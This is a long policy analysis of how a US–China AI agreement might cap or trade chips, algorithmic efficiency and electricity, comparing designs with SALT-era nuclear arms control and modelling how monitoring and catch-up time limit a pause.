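Beijing talks about equality in general terms. In September 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called for a "fair and equitable" system of global AI governance and for relations with the United States based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). Like the "principle of equality" that Nixon and Brezhnev endorsed in 1972, this language includes no number. Chinese leaders could use it either to support an equal stock or to argue that no limit is fair while Washington controls what China may buy.

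Beijing does object openly to those controls. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rules of 16 November. Global Times is a state newspaper, so it is a good guide to what Beijing wants to say in public, but not to what Chinese leaders would accept in private.

### The dialogue of 2026

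Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. Each government described the talks in its own words, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese government announced an "AI Dialogue". Both said that they would discuss risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Asked about the American term, the Chinese foreign ministry said that it respected Washington's wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

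Bessent added in November that he expected the two governments to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in control of them (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). These are exchanges of information, and the official descriptions mention no limits on chips or training.

The incident channel may still require the two governments to agree on a threshold. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both would first have to make their companies report serious incidents. They would then have to decide how serious an incident must be before one government warns the other. The rule would be equal because the same threshold would apply to both countries, and neither would have to give up any chips.

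Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit's modest results might already be close to the most that U.S.-China relations would allow. He argued that the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. On his account, neither country has much reason to accept parity, since the United States would have to give up its lead and China its hope of taking the lead.

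Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people must always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Global Times reported that Xi also said AI should always remain under human control. But VOA found no mention of the military agreement in any written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor the agreement or what counts as a major military action.

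The Shenzhen understanding applies the same duty to both countries, so neither has to admit to being behind. It was probably easy to agree on for that reason, and because it doesn't limit anything an inspector could count. The two governments had planned another round of the AI dialogue for November, but Reuters' report on Shenzhen, carried by AsiaOne, does not mention one. Trump and Xi were due to meet next in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs and the trade truce still to settle.

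### Better algorithms on the same chips

Critics of an equal count object that compute is only part of what makes AI capable. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability developers get from a given amount of compute, keeps improving. Scher and colleagues concede that models trained at the limit they propose would become more capable as algorithms and data improved, possibly much more capable by the time an agreement took effect.

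Suppose each country has 5 million chips and algorithmic efficiency doubles every year in both. After three years, each country's chips can do what 40 million could have done at the start. The countries are still equal, but a treaty meant to hold AI at a safe level has failed. Now suppose that efficiency doubles every year in one country and grows by only 50% a year in the other. After three years, the first country gets about 2.4 times as much from the same number of chips, so the treaty has also failed to keep them equal.

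Defenders of the count can reasonably reply that a small, temporary difference in algorithms may be easier to accept than a lasting gap of 6 million chips. New algorithms spread when researchers publish them or change jobs, and the six-month gap that Scher and colleagues estimate suggests that neither country keeps a big lead for long. Developers also need chips to test new ideas, so equal stocks would give both countries similar capacity to experiment.

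That answer does not address rising capability. To limit it, Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence, as well as research that would make the agreement harder to verify. They would look for violations through interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods. Such a ban might slow progress considerably, since most researchers would not want to risk prosecution. But it lacks the main advantage of a chip count, because inspectors cannot count ideas, and a government could cheat with a small team and very little equipment.

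The other remedy is to lower the limit as algorithms improve, which Scher and colleagues' plan allows. The two governments would have to agree each time, and Fujimoto and Benz warn that AI could change faster than diplomats can negotiate. Chips would also become less useful as a unit for comparing the two sides. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every year, the limit on training would have to fall from 10^24 operations to 1.25 × 10^23 after three years to hold capability steady. Sixteen H100s, the largest group allowed outside monitored facilities, could then reach the limit in six months instead of four years. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller groups of chips.

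## The case for trading chips against algorithms and energy

An equal limit on chips would ignore algorithms and electricity. The United States would lose its largest advantage, while China would keep a much bigger electricity supply and whatever skill its companies have gained from working with less compute. Someone who favors offsetting advantages would let the United States have more chips and count China's strengths as making up the difference.

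An offset would let each country keep what it values most. If State A has 8 million chips and State B has 2 million, both could keep those totals. Americans who might accept a slower pace still want to keep their lead. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China, according to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

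Beijing has just as little reason to restrict its power stations for an AI treaty. The Business Times' *China ramps up energy boom flagged by Musk* cites a forecast that data centres will use about 2 per cent of China's electricity in 2030, compared with almost 7 per cent of America's.

An offset might also be easier to defend in the Senate than SALT I was, because this time the United States would have the higher total. The treaty would meet the test in Jackson's amendment, and a senator who compared only the totals would have no reason to object. Chinese leaders would have a harder time defending the terms at home.

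### Getting more from fewer chips

Chinese companies turned to efficiency because they were short of chips. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, blamed the shortage on export controls, weaker Chinese chips and a lack of capital. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes some of the companies' methods, including mixture-of-experts models, which save computation by using only part of the model for each piece of text.

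The best-known example is DeepSeek's R1, which appeared within months of OpenAI's o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computation as o1, although the figure for o1 is a guess. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, compared a later DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, with GPT-5.4 mini, the American model that came closest on price. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that V4 Pro was more cost-efficient on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher than GPT-5.4 mini's.

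Chinese models are still less capable than American ones. CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models, and Epoch AI found an average gap of seven months since 2023. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) says the gap could grow to nine months because of export controls and an American crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

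Distillation makes it harder to claim that China leads in algorithms. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts did not think this was the only explanation for their progress. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. American negotiators would probably not accept that China had an advantage of its own if they thought it came from copying American models. Chinese negotiators could answer that the models are just as capable wherever the advantage came from.

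*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) found little sign of a special Chinese advantage. It compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and estimated how much performance each developer got from a given amount of training compute. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, while Microsoft, at the top of the range, used it about 60 times as efficiently. Two models from the same company could differ in efficiency by a factor of 40. A country's efficiency is therefore hard to express as one number, because it depends so much on which models are chosen. The data are also too old to include most of the Chinese models that now attract attention.

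### Pricing a lead in algorithms

An offset needs an exchange rate between chips and algorithms. The simplest assumption is that capability depends on the two multiplied together:

Capability = chips × algorithmic efficiency

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, gave early support for this when they observed that gains in hardware and algorithms multiply. On this assumption, a state with a quarter of its rival's chips needs four times the efficiency to be equal. How long a lead that requires depends on how fast efficiency grows:

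Lead in months = 12 × log(chip ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth in efficiency)

If efficiency grows 16-fold a year, for example, it grows fourfold in six months, so a six-month lead makes up for a 4:1 gap in chips. The last column of the table shows how many ordinary chips State B's 2 million would be worth if State B had that six-month lead.

| Growth in efficiency per year | Lead needed to offset a 4:1 chip gap | Value of 2 million chips with a six-month lead |
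|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15 months | 3.5 million |
| 6 times | 9 months | 4.9 million |
| 16 times | 6 months | 8 million |
| 60 times | 4 months | 15.5 million |

All four growth rates come from serious research. The lowest is the older standard estimate, based on the first stage of training in models from 2012 to 2023. The next comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which puts 179 models on a single scale of capability using their scores on 38 tests. Meta had used the same methods and data but different amounts of compute within each of three families of Llama models, so the researchers could use those families to estimate how much extra compute improves capability. They attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better algorithms and data.

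The central estimate was that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but the range ran from no improvement to fiftyfold. The result depended heavily on the choice of Llama family, with Llama 2 implying a fourfold yearly gain and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one. A negotiator who preferred the Llama 2 figure would say that State B needs a 12-month lead, while one who preferred the Llama 3.1 figure would say it needs less than six months.

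The two highest rates are from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. For each of a series of capability levels, the paper tracks the least training compute that had reached that level by a given date. The median rate across the levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold. Results for individual levels ranged from about twofold to about 30,000-fold.

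In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader objected that such a wide spread suggested an unreliable method. The MIRI researcher reran the analysis without two disputed models. The weighted average fell to 44×, while the median stayed at 16×. The researcher's forecast for the following year was 20×, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure would be between 2× and 200×.

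The two groups measured different things, so better data would not settle all of this. MIRI measured catch-up, or how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Distillation makes catching up easier, but Ho and colleagues left out distilled models because they wanted to know how much compute the leaders needed. The two governments would have to decide which of these the treaty should reward.

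They would also have opposite interests in the answer. State A wants to show that State B's algorithms are worth many chips, since that would justify a lower ceiling for State B. If both sides accept that State B is six months ahead, State A can cite the rate of 60 to argue that State B needs only about 1 million chips to match State A's 8 million, while State B can cite the rate of 3 and ask for 4.6 million. Jackson and Semenov argued the same way in 1972, each stressing what the other side had.

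A neutral expert could not easily settle the argument. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviewed published estimates of algorithmic progress and found that, including their margins of error, they ranged from a factor of about 1.1 to 300 a year. A lead would need more than 14 years to offset a 4:1 gap at the lowest rate, and less than three months at the highest. The review's best guess was a factor of 10 a year, with the caveat that this guess could easily change. The governments could still agree on a rate, but they could not claim to have measured it.

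The assumed rate of efficiency growth can even change which country seems to have the better algorithms. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Suppose American companies train with ten times as much compute as Chinese ones, and Chinese models are seven months behind. If efficiency grows threefold a year, compute and efficiency together grow fifteenfold a year, or by a factor of 4.9 in seven months. That is about half the Americans' tenfold advantage in compute, so Chinese developers must be getting about twice as much from each operation.

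If efficiency grows 16-fold a year, the combined growth is 80-fold a year, or nearly 13-fold in seven months. The American lead is then larger than compute alone can explain, so American developers have better algorithms, by a factor of about 1.3. Whether China has an advantage to trade therefore depends on the assumed rate of efficiency growth, even with the same models and the same seven-month gap.

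The multiplication itself may also be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older one. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at the smaller of two scales and 26 times as efficient with 30 times more compute. The training runs were tiny, so they are weak evidence about today's largest models. But if important new algorithms work this way, the country with more chips gets more out of each one, and a fixed exchange rate would understate its advantage.

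### Electricity without chips

China's lead in electricity is much easier to establish. It generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times the American total, according to The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*. Official figures in The Business Times show it added 543 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity that year. The United States added 53 GW, according to *AI电力战决定胜负 中国2025新增容量近美10倍* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN.

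China also seems to have plenty of power to spare. Global Times' *China's electricity generation capacity hits 4.04 billion kilowatts by end-June* (2026) puts total capacity at 4,040 GW and record peak demand at 1,551 GW. Without wind and solar, which depend on the weather, China would still have had about 2,090 GW, about 540 GW more than peak demand. Not all of that is available at any one time, and some is far from where it is needed. Exame's *Capacidade elétrica coloca a China à frente na disputa por inteligência artificial* (2026) notes that China's renewable power is mostly in the west, while its big data centres are in the east.

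But electricity cannot take the place of chips, because a data centre needs both:

Chips running = the smaller of (chips owned) and (power available ÷ power per chip)

If each chip needs 1.4 kW, including cooling, State B's 2 million chips use 2.8 GW, about 0.5 per cent of the generating capacity China added in 2025. Another 10 GW of spare capacity would give State B no more AI until more chips arrived, but it could then power 7 million of them without waiting for a new power station.

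Spare power is therefore mainly a capacity to expand quickly, like Soviet throw-weight in 1972. But the Soviet Union could make the extra warheads itself, while China still has trouble making enough good chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes this to American controls on chipmaking equipment, and adds that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and buggy.

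Abundant power helps China use worse chips. Huawei links hundreds of its own processors into systems that are meant to compete with Nvidia's but use considerably more electricity. If a Chinese chip did a third of the work of an H100 for the same power, China would need 6 million chips and 8.4 GW to match 2 million H100s. China could easily supply the extra 5.6 GW, which is about 1 per cent of the generating capacity it added in 2025, but it would struggle to make the extra 4 million chips.

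Cheap electricity saves little relative to the price of a chip. Chinese data centres pay about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, a third of the American price, according to VietTimes' *Trung Quốc bùng nổ năng lượng nhằm san lấp khoảng cách AI*. That saves about $740 a year on a chip that runs continuously. An H100 costs roughly $31,000 at the price Scher and colleagues used, so the yearly saving is 2 to 3 per cent of the chip's price.

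The better argument for counting energy is that the United States may not be able to switch on all the chips it owns. State A needs 11.2 GW for its 8 million chips. If it has only 7 GW, it can run 5 million, and a count of its chips overstates what it can use by 3 million. VietTimes reports that American data centres could be short 44 GW by 2028, enough to run about 31 million chips. In that case, another gigawatt would be worth a lot to the United States and almost nothing to China. The two countries cannot simply swap chips for power, because electricity does not cross the Pacific and Washington restricts sales of the best American chips.

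People on both sides talk as if electricity were worth more than this. OpenAI has warned Washington of an "electron gap", and *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, describes electricity as America's weakest point and possibly one of the biggest deciding factors in the race. Qian thinks Americans often mistake Chinese resources for useful capabilities, and the arithmetic above supports that view. If American negotiators asked Beijing to accept fewer chips because it had so much electricity, Chinese officials would probably play down electricity's importance.

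### After signature

The three assets would change at very different speeds once the two governments had signed.

The balance in algorithms would change fastest. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1, and a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, seven months after its release. As Epoch AI points out, American and Chinese companies can copy each other, and copying is easier when a company publishes its model, as DeepSeek does. If China accepted fewer chips because its algorithms were better, American companies could soon run the same algorithms on four times as many chips. China would then be in the same position as the United States when it had lost its lead in MIRVs but was still held to a lower launcher limit.

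China might also find it hard to regain the lead. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. A treaty that gave the United States more chips would also let it run more experiments.

Some of the leakage depends on what companies and governments decide. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a market commentary, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that a sixteenfold American lead in training compute would be worth about 13 months without distillation. Distillation cuts that lead roughly in half. The estimate is second-hand, but if it is about right, American companies could add several months to their lead by blocking access to their models, without breaking any limit on chips.

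Chips lose their value more slowly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year, so after five years the same money buys 3.7 times as much. A country has to keep replacing its chips to stay at its ceiling, but the ceiling lasts as long as the treaty.

China's advantage in electric power would last longest. New transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies, according to The Straits Times, and China plans to add another 1,500 GW of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030. The United States could not close that gap during a short agreement. But while China was at its chip limit, most of the extra power would not help its AI. It would matter if the treaty broke down and both countries rushed to expand.

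### Reviewing the exchange rate

Defenders of offsets would handle this drift by revaluing the assets. The two governments could measure chips, algorithms and power again every year and adjust the chip ceilings to restore the balance.

This could work for chips and power, because inspectors can test how fast a new chip is and a power station is hard to hide. Algorithms are more difficult, because a small change in the estimated lead can change the number of chips needed for parity by millions. Suppose the governments agree that algorithmic efficiency grows 16-fold a year and that State B is six months ahead, so that its 2 million chips equal State A's 8 million. A year later, State B's lead has shrunk to three months. To restore parity, State B would have to increase its stock to 4 million chips, or State A would have to cut its stock to 4 million.

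A new statistical estimate could upset the balance even if neither country's technology had changed. If State B were still six months ahead but experts now thought efficiency grew only sixfold a year, State B would be entitled to 3.3 million chips. The additional 1.3 million would cost about $40 billion.

A test by Ho and colleagues suggests how often such a review might go wrong. When they simulated a sudden doubling in the speed of AI progress, their method detected it within two or three months under realistic conditions. When they simulated progress at a constant speed, the method still detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of cases on average. At that rate, five independent yearly reviews would have a 91 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Real reviews would share much of their data, so the true chance would be different. A treaty review would also be harder, because it would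 have to compare two countries whose companies keep their methods secret. The researchers recommend using their method only to flag possible changes for further study.

Each country would also have a reason to hide its progress. State B gets more chips if its lead seems to have disappeared, so its companies might hold back their best model until the review is over. For the same reason, State A would want its own algorithms to look poor. Reviewers could detect this only with records of how much compute each model took, which companies seldom publish. MIRI had to leave out many leading commercial models because it had no good figures for them.

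A yearly review might come too late, because under most published growth rates the lead is less than a year long. Reviews every three months would catch changes sooner but produce more false alarms, and each review would be a new negotiation in which one side had to accept fewer chips. The two governments could instead skip reviews and let the agreement expire before the lead does. Defenders of SALT I said its five-year term would work this way. But an agreement based on a six-month lead in algorithms could last only a few months, and SALT I took two and a half years to negotiate.

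## Equal AI totals with unequal terms beneath them

An equal chip ceiling would probably require the leading country to give up millions of chips, and trading chips against algorithms requires an exchange rate that nobody can measure. Nuclear negotiators often handled a similar difficulty by announcing the same total for both countries and putting the differences in other clauses. Washington and Beijing could try this with AI. The examples below again use State A, which has 8 million chips, and State B, which has 2 million.

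### Freedom to mix

Freedom to mix would give both states the same total capacity and let each choose its own chips. Under a ceiling equivalent to 5 million H100s, State B could use 15 million domestic chips that each do a third of an H100's work. Those chips would need 21 GW of power, while State A's H100s would need 7 GW. A country with China's spare electricity could supply that, so State B could use its energy advantage without any exchange rate in the treaty.

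Letting each state choose how to use its chips is riskier. Suppose State A uses 4 million of its 5 million chips to serve customers and 1 million to train new models, while State B does the reverse. State B then has four times as much compute for training under the same total. State A could match that only by making its companies turn customers away.

### Unequal sublimits

A sublimit on training would close that gap, and it need not be the same for both states. The treaty might allow each state 8 million chips in total but let State A train on 4 million and State B on 2 million. If half of State A's chips already serve customers, neither state gives up anything by signing. Such terms would be easy to accept but would restrain little, because State B would still have plenty of room to grow.

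Inspectors would have to tell training chips from the rest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests limiting connection speeds between groups of chips. In its example, 128 chips have fast links to each other but very slow links to the outside. The group can answer users' questions in text, but it can't exchange data with other chips fast enough to join a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the company's code.

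The method is less useful for some newer kinds of training. Developers now improve finished models by having them attempt many problems and rewarding good answers, and much of that work is running the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges that governments may later need to cover this stage too.

### Chips that count for less

An AI treaty could borrow the idea behind New START's bomber rule and count a chip with restricted connections as a quarter of an ordinary one. Under a ceiling of 5 million, State A could then keep all its chips by restricting half of them:

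4 million ordinary chips + (4 million restricted chips × ¼) = 5 million

State B, which now has 2 million chips, could report a total of 5 million by adding either 3 million ordinary chips or 12 million restricted ones. With the restricted chips, it would own 14 million, far more than State A. Negotiators who chose the discount to help State A might not notice how many more chips it allowed State B to own.

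State B would have its own reason to worry. If the treaty collapsed, State A could remove the restrictions and would then have 8 million unrestricted chips, 3 million more than it had reported.

The choice of whose chips to count can also conceal a concession. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips in other countries supply about a fifth of China's AI compute. They supply a third of what China can use to train its most advanced models, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. A treaty that counted chips by location would leave them out of China's total.

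### Unequal limits with an end date

Ford brought an offer of this kind to Vladivostok. An AI treaty could freeze the two states' stocks at 8 million and 2 million for three years and then limit each state to 5 million.

State B would have good reason to distrust the promise, because it would accept the inequality first, while State A would have to give up 3 million chips on a single day three years later, possibly under a different government. Annual steps would reduce that risk by moving the limits from 8 and 2 million chips to 7 and 3, then 6 and 4, then 5 and 5. If State A left after the first year, State B would already have been allowed to add a million chips.

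Gradual cuts would also be cheaper for State A, because it could make them by not replacing some of the chips that wear out. If a fifth of its original stock wore out each year, it could buy 600,000 replacements annually and still meet the schedule.

### Compensation outside the count

State A could instead keep its chips and give State B something else, such as access to its best models, a share of the income from AI or the use of some of its data centres. If State A rented 3 million chips to State B's companies, each state could use 5 million, but State A would still own 8 million.

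State A could also easily cut off that access. For example, the American rule of 16 November 2026 requires suppliers to get a licence before sending chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s, according to ChinaTalk. American officials will judge applications case by case, and the rule does not list the factors they will consider. A Chinese negotiator who accepted fewer chips in return for rented ones would want protection against a similar rule, and Congress would probably dislike giving it.

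Some in the United States also oppose sharing models. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would keep export controls and access to American models out of the talks with China. They want a modest exchange of technical practice instead of arms-control bargaining. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* argues that America's main task is to avoid squandering its advantage, which includes not making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

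The table sets out three of these designs with the objections each state might hear at home.

| Design | State A | State B | Objection in State A | Objection in State B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million each, with training sublimits | 8 million chips, 4 million for training | 8 million chips, 2 million for training | The rival may quadruple its stock | The rival may train on twice as many chips |
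| 5 million each, with restricted chips counted as a quarter | 4 million ordinary and 4 million restricted | 5 million ordinary, or 2 million ordinary and 12 million restricted | The rival may own 14 million chips | The rival reports 5 million chips but owns 8 million |
| 5 million each after three annual steps | 8, 7, 6, then 5 million | 2, 3, 4, then 5 million | The country gives up 3 million chips while its rival grows | The rival may leave before the limits are equal |

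State A's military planners might object most to the second design, and its AI companies to the third. A State B official who wanted to announce equal numbers immediately could accept the first or second design, but not the third.

### Plan A and the American lead

The fullest published plan for a US–China agreement is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. The group, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, released the plan in July 2026. Plan A is written as a story about what governments should do, and the group stresses that it is a recommendation, not a prediction.

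In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* explains that the two countries temporarily stop developing new models but keep using existing ones. Most other countries join them by 2030. AI systems then improve under supervision until 2035, when they match top human experts, and governments hold them at about that level until 2040.

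Plan A would give up the American lead in algorithms. All AI research would become public, and dozens of companies around the world would catch up with the leaders. Plan A argues that AI companies compete mainly on secret algorithms, so sharing them would remove much of the reason to race. It would also remove the need for an exchange rate between chips and algorithms, because neither country would have better algorithms to trade. If capability is chips multiplied by efficiency, State A would then be four times as capable as State B, the same as its lead in chips.

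Chips are harder to settle under Plan A, which would let production of compute and robots grow no more than fourfold a year. The American cap in 2032 would be 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion H100s. An equal growth rate preserves whatever ratio the countries start with. If both stocks grew fourfold in a year, State A would have 32 million chips and State B 8 million, and the gap would have widened from 6 million to 24 million.

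*Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, expects these caps to be the hardest part to negotiate because no starting point would obviously suit both countries. It considers caps per head of population, which would reduce China's lead, and caps based on what each country already has, which the United States would oppose. The review mainly discusses robots, and for chips the interests would probably be reversed. If State A had America's population and State B had China's, an equal number of chips per person would give State A about 2 million of the combined 10 million and State B about 8 million. American negotiators would reject that split, even though it is also a kind of equality.

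*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a related complaint, that Plan A is only half a deal because it has no procedures for making decisions. The two governments would have to keep deciding how fast capability could rise and how to adjust the caps. If they left the method for those decisions open to get the agreement signed, they would repeat the mistake of Vladivostok, where leaving one kind of missile undefined led to years of argument.

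Kokotajlo's group tries to make the agreement hard to break. Each country would regulate its own companies while the other checked the results, and about 99 per cent of the relevant compute sits in data centres large enough to declare, according to a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo by Rodriguez and Cox. Each country would also be able to destroy the other's computers if the agreement broke down. But Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that Plan A pauses software while hardware accumulates. Compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, so a race that started after a breakdown would be much faster than one today.

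### An agreement that binds mainly one side

The leading country might not want a reciprocal agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the United States may not need one if export controls and very strong protection of its models preserve its lead. The US government could then, at least for a while, regulate its own companies without fearing that a foreign rival would overtake them.

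A largely one-directional agreement would be an attempt to make that position permanent. State B would accept inspections and stop training advanced models, while State A kept its 8 million chips and followed rules it wrote for itself. In return, State B might get access to State A's models and a promise about how State A would use them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has roughly this form, since most of its members renounced nuclear weapons in return for help with civil nuclear power and the nuclear powers' promise to negotiate disarmament.

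China has been on the privileged side of such a bargain since 1992, when it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as one of the five countries allowed to keep their nuclear weapons. It would be very hard to persuade Beijing to take the other side in an AI agreement. An equal chip total might make the deal look fairer, but it would mean little if only one country could use its chips to train new models.

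### A clock on the agreement

Under equal terms, the leader has less time to respond to cheating as the follower gets stronger, a disadvantage that doesn't appear in the totals. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up what the leader has already discovered.

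If the leader stops, diffusion fades as the gap closes, and the follower takes longer than six months to catch up. In the simplest version of the model, where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed:

Catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*

*u* is the progress from diffusion divided by the progress from the follower's own research when the leader stops. If *u* is 3.9, the ratio is 2, so a six-month lead gives the leader 12 months.

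In the full model, both countries pause, but their compute keeps doubling every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later has more chips to use. It would take 12 months to catch up if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after a year and 5.7 months if it started after two years, even though neither country's best AI model has changed.

Gan then asks when both countries would be willing to pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. In the main example, a country gets a value of 2.5 from a mutual pause, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1.0 from an open race. The monitoring needed, measured as the expected number of findings per month if a country cheats, is:

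Monitoring needed = ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)] ÷ months available = 0.383 ÷ months available

Each country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, and each unit of monitoring costs it 27, so it will accept at most 0.056 findings per month (1.5 ÷ 27). That rate is enough only if the leader has at least 6.9 months to respond. After 18.9 months, the follower can catch up in less than 6.9 months, and the monitoring needed costs more than the pause is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring moves that point to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting.

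The direction of this result is more trustworthy than the dates, since Gan chose the values without evidence of how much a government cares about survival or control over AI. With the much higher risk of catastrophe in the scenario behind the model, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Deterrence is also weaker than it sounds. At the minimum level of monitoring, a government would still have a 68 per cent chance of cheating successfully, and it complies only because the gamble is no better than the pause.

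The model also treats any overtaking as decisive. In the main example, a follower that cheats overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the final stage first if it restarts on schedule after three years.

Under Gan's assumptions, States A and B have poor prospects for a lasting agreement. In the model, a quarter of the compute gives half the research speed, so if State B uses its chips as well as State A does, its research is much faster than that of Gan's main follower, which runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's speed. The closest cases in Gan's results suggest a catch-up time of 6 to 7.6 months and an agreement that lasts at most two and a half months. With equal compute, the catch-up time falls to 4.4 months, and at the standard monitoring cost the agreement never starts.

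Numerical equality would therefore require better monitoring than an unequal freeze. But a fixed ceiling on total compute would also stop the growth that limits how long Gan's example lasts. Plan A would allow fourfold growth a year, which is the doubling every six months that Gan assumes. On Forethought's figures, growth slows to about a doubling a year after 2033. By a rough calculation, Gan's example would then last a little over three years, still less than Plan A's five-year pause.

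The model gives some support to compensating the follower outside the chip count. Suppose the leader gives the follower a benefit worth 0.1 on Gan's scale, so that the pause is worth 2.4 to the leader and 2.6 to the follower, and the follower loses that benefit if it cheats. By the same formulas, the agreement then lasts until about month 22 instead of month 18.9, because the follower has more to lose but no extra chips to cheat with.

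### If critics read the small print

An agreement with equal totals but unequal terms may win support because most people never look beyond the total. The private letter that Brezhnev wanted from Ford in 1974 would have relied on this. But critics can undo that support by pointing to the unequal terms, as SALT II's opponents did with the heavy missiles.

A government that agrees to equal totals with unequal sublimits has not deceived anyone if it publishes and defends the sublimits, even if the totals get most of the attention. SALT II's sublimits were in the treaty, and senators spent months arguing about them. But publishing the sublimits gives up part of the political advantage of equal totals. A training limit of 4 million chips for one country and 2 million for the other is as easy to compare as two totals, so critics in State B could attack it just as SALT I's critics attacked its launcher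 limits.

Counting rules are harder to attack in a sentence, but they are also harder to defend once someone calculates the actual totals. A minister in State B who had promised equality would have to explain why a rival with 8 million chips was reporting 5 million. Unequal limits with a known end date would be easier to defend, because negotiators could admit the inequality from the start and say when it will end.

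Concealing unequal terms would probably fail quickly for AI anyway. Outside researchers already publish estimates of Chinese compute and argue about how many months each American rule adds to the US lead. Chip companies would read every definition closely, because a small change in what counts could be worth billions of dollars to them. Even if the public didn't follow the details, it would soon hear about them from people who did.
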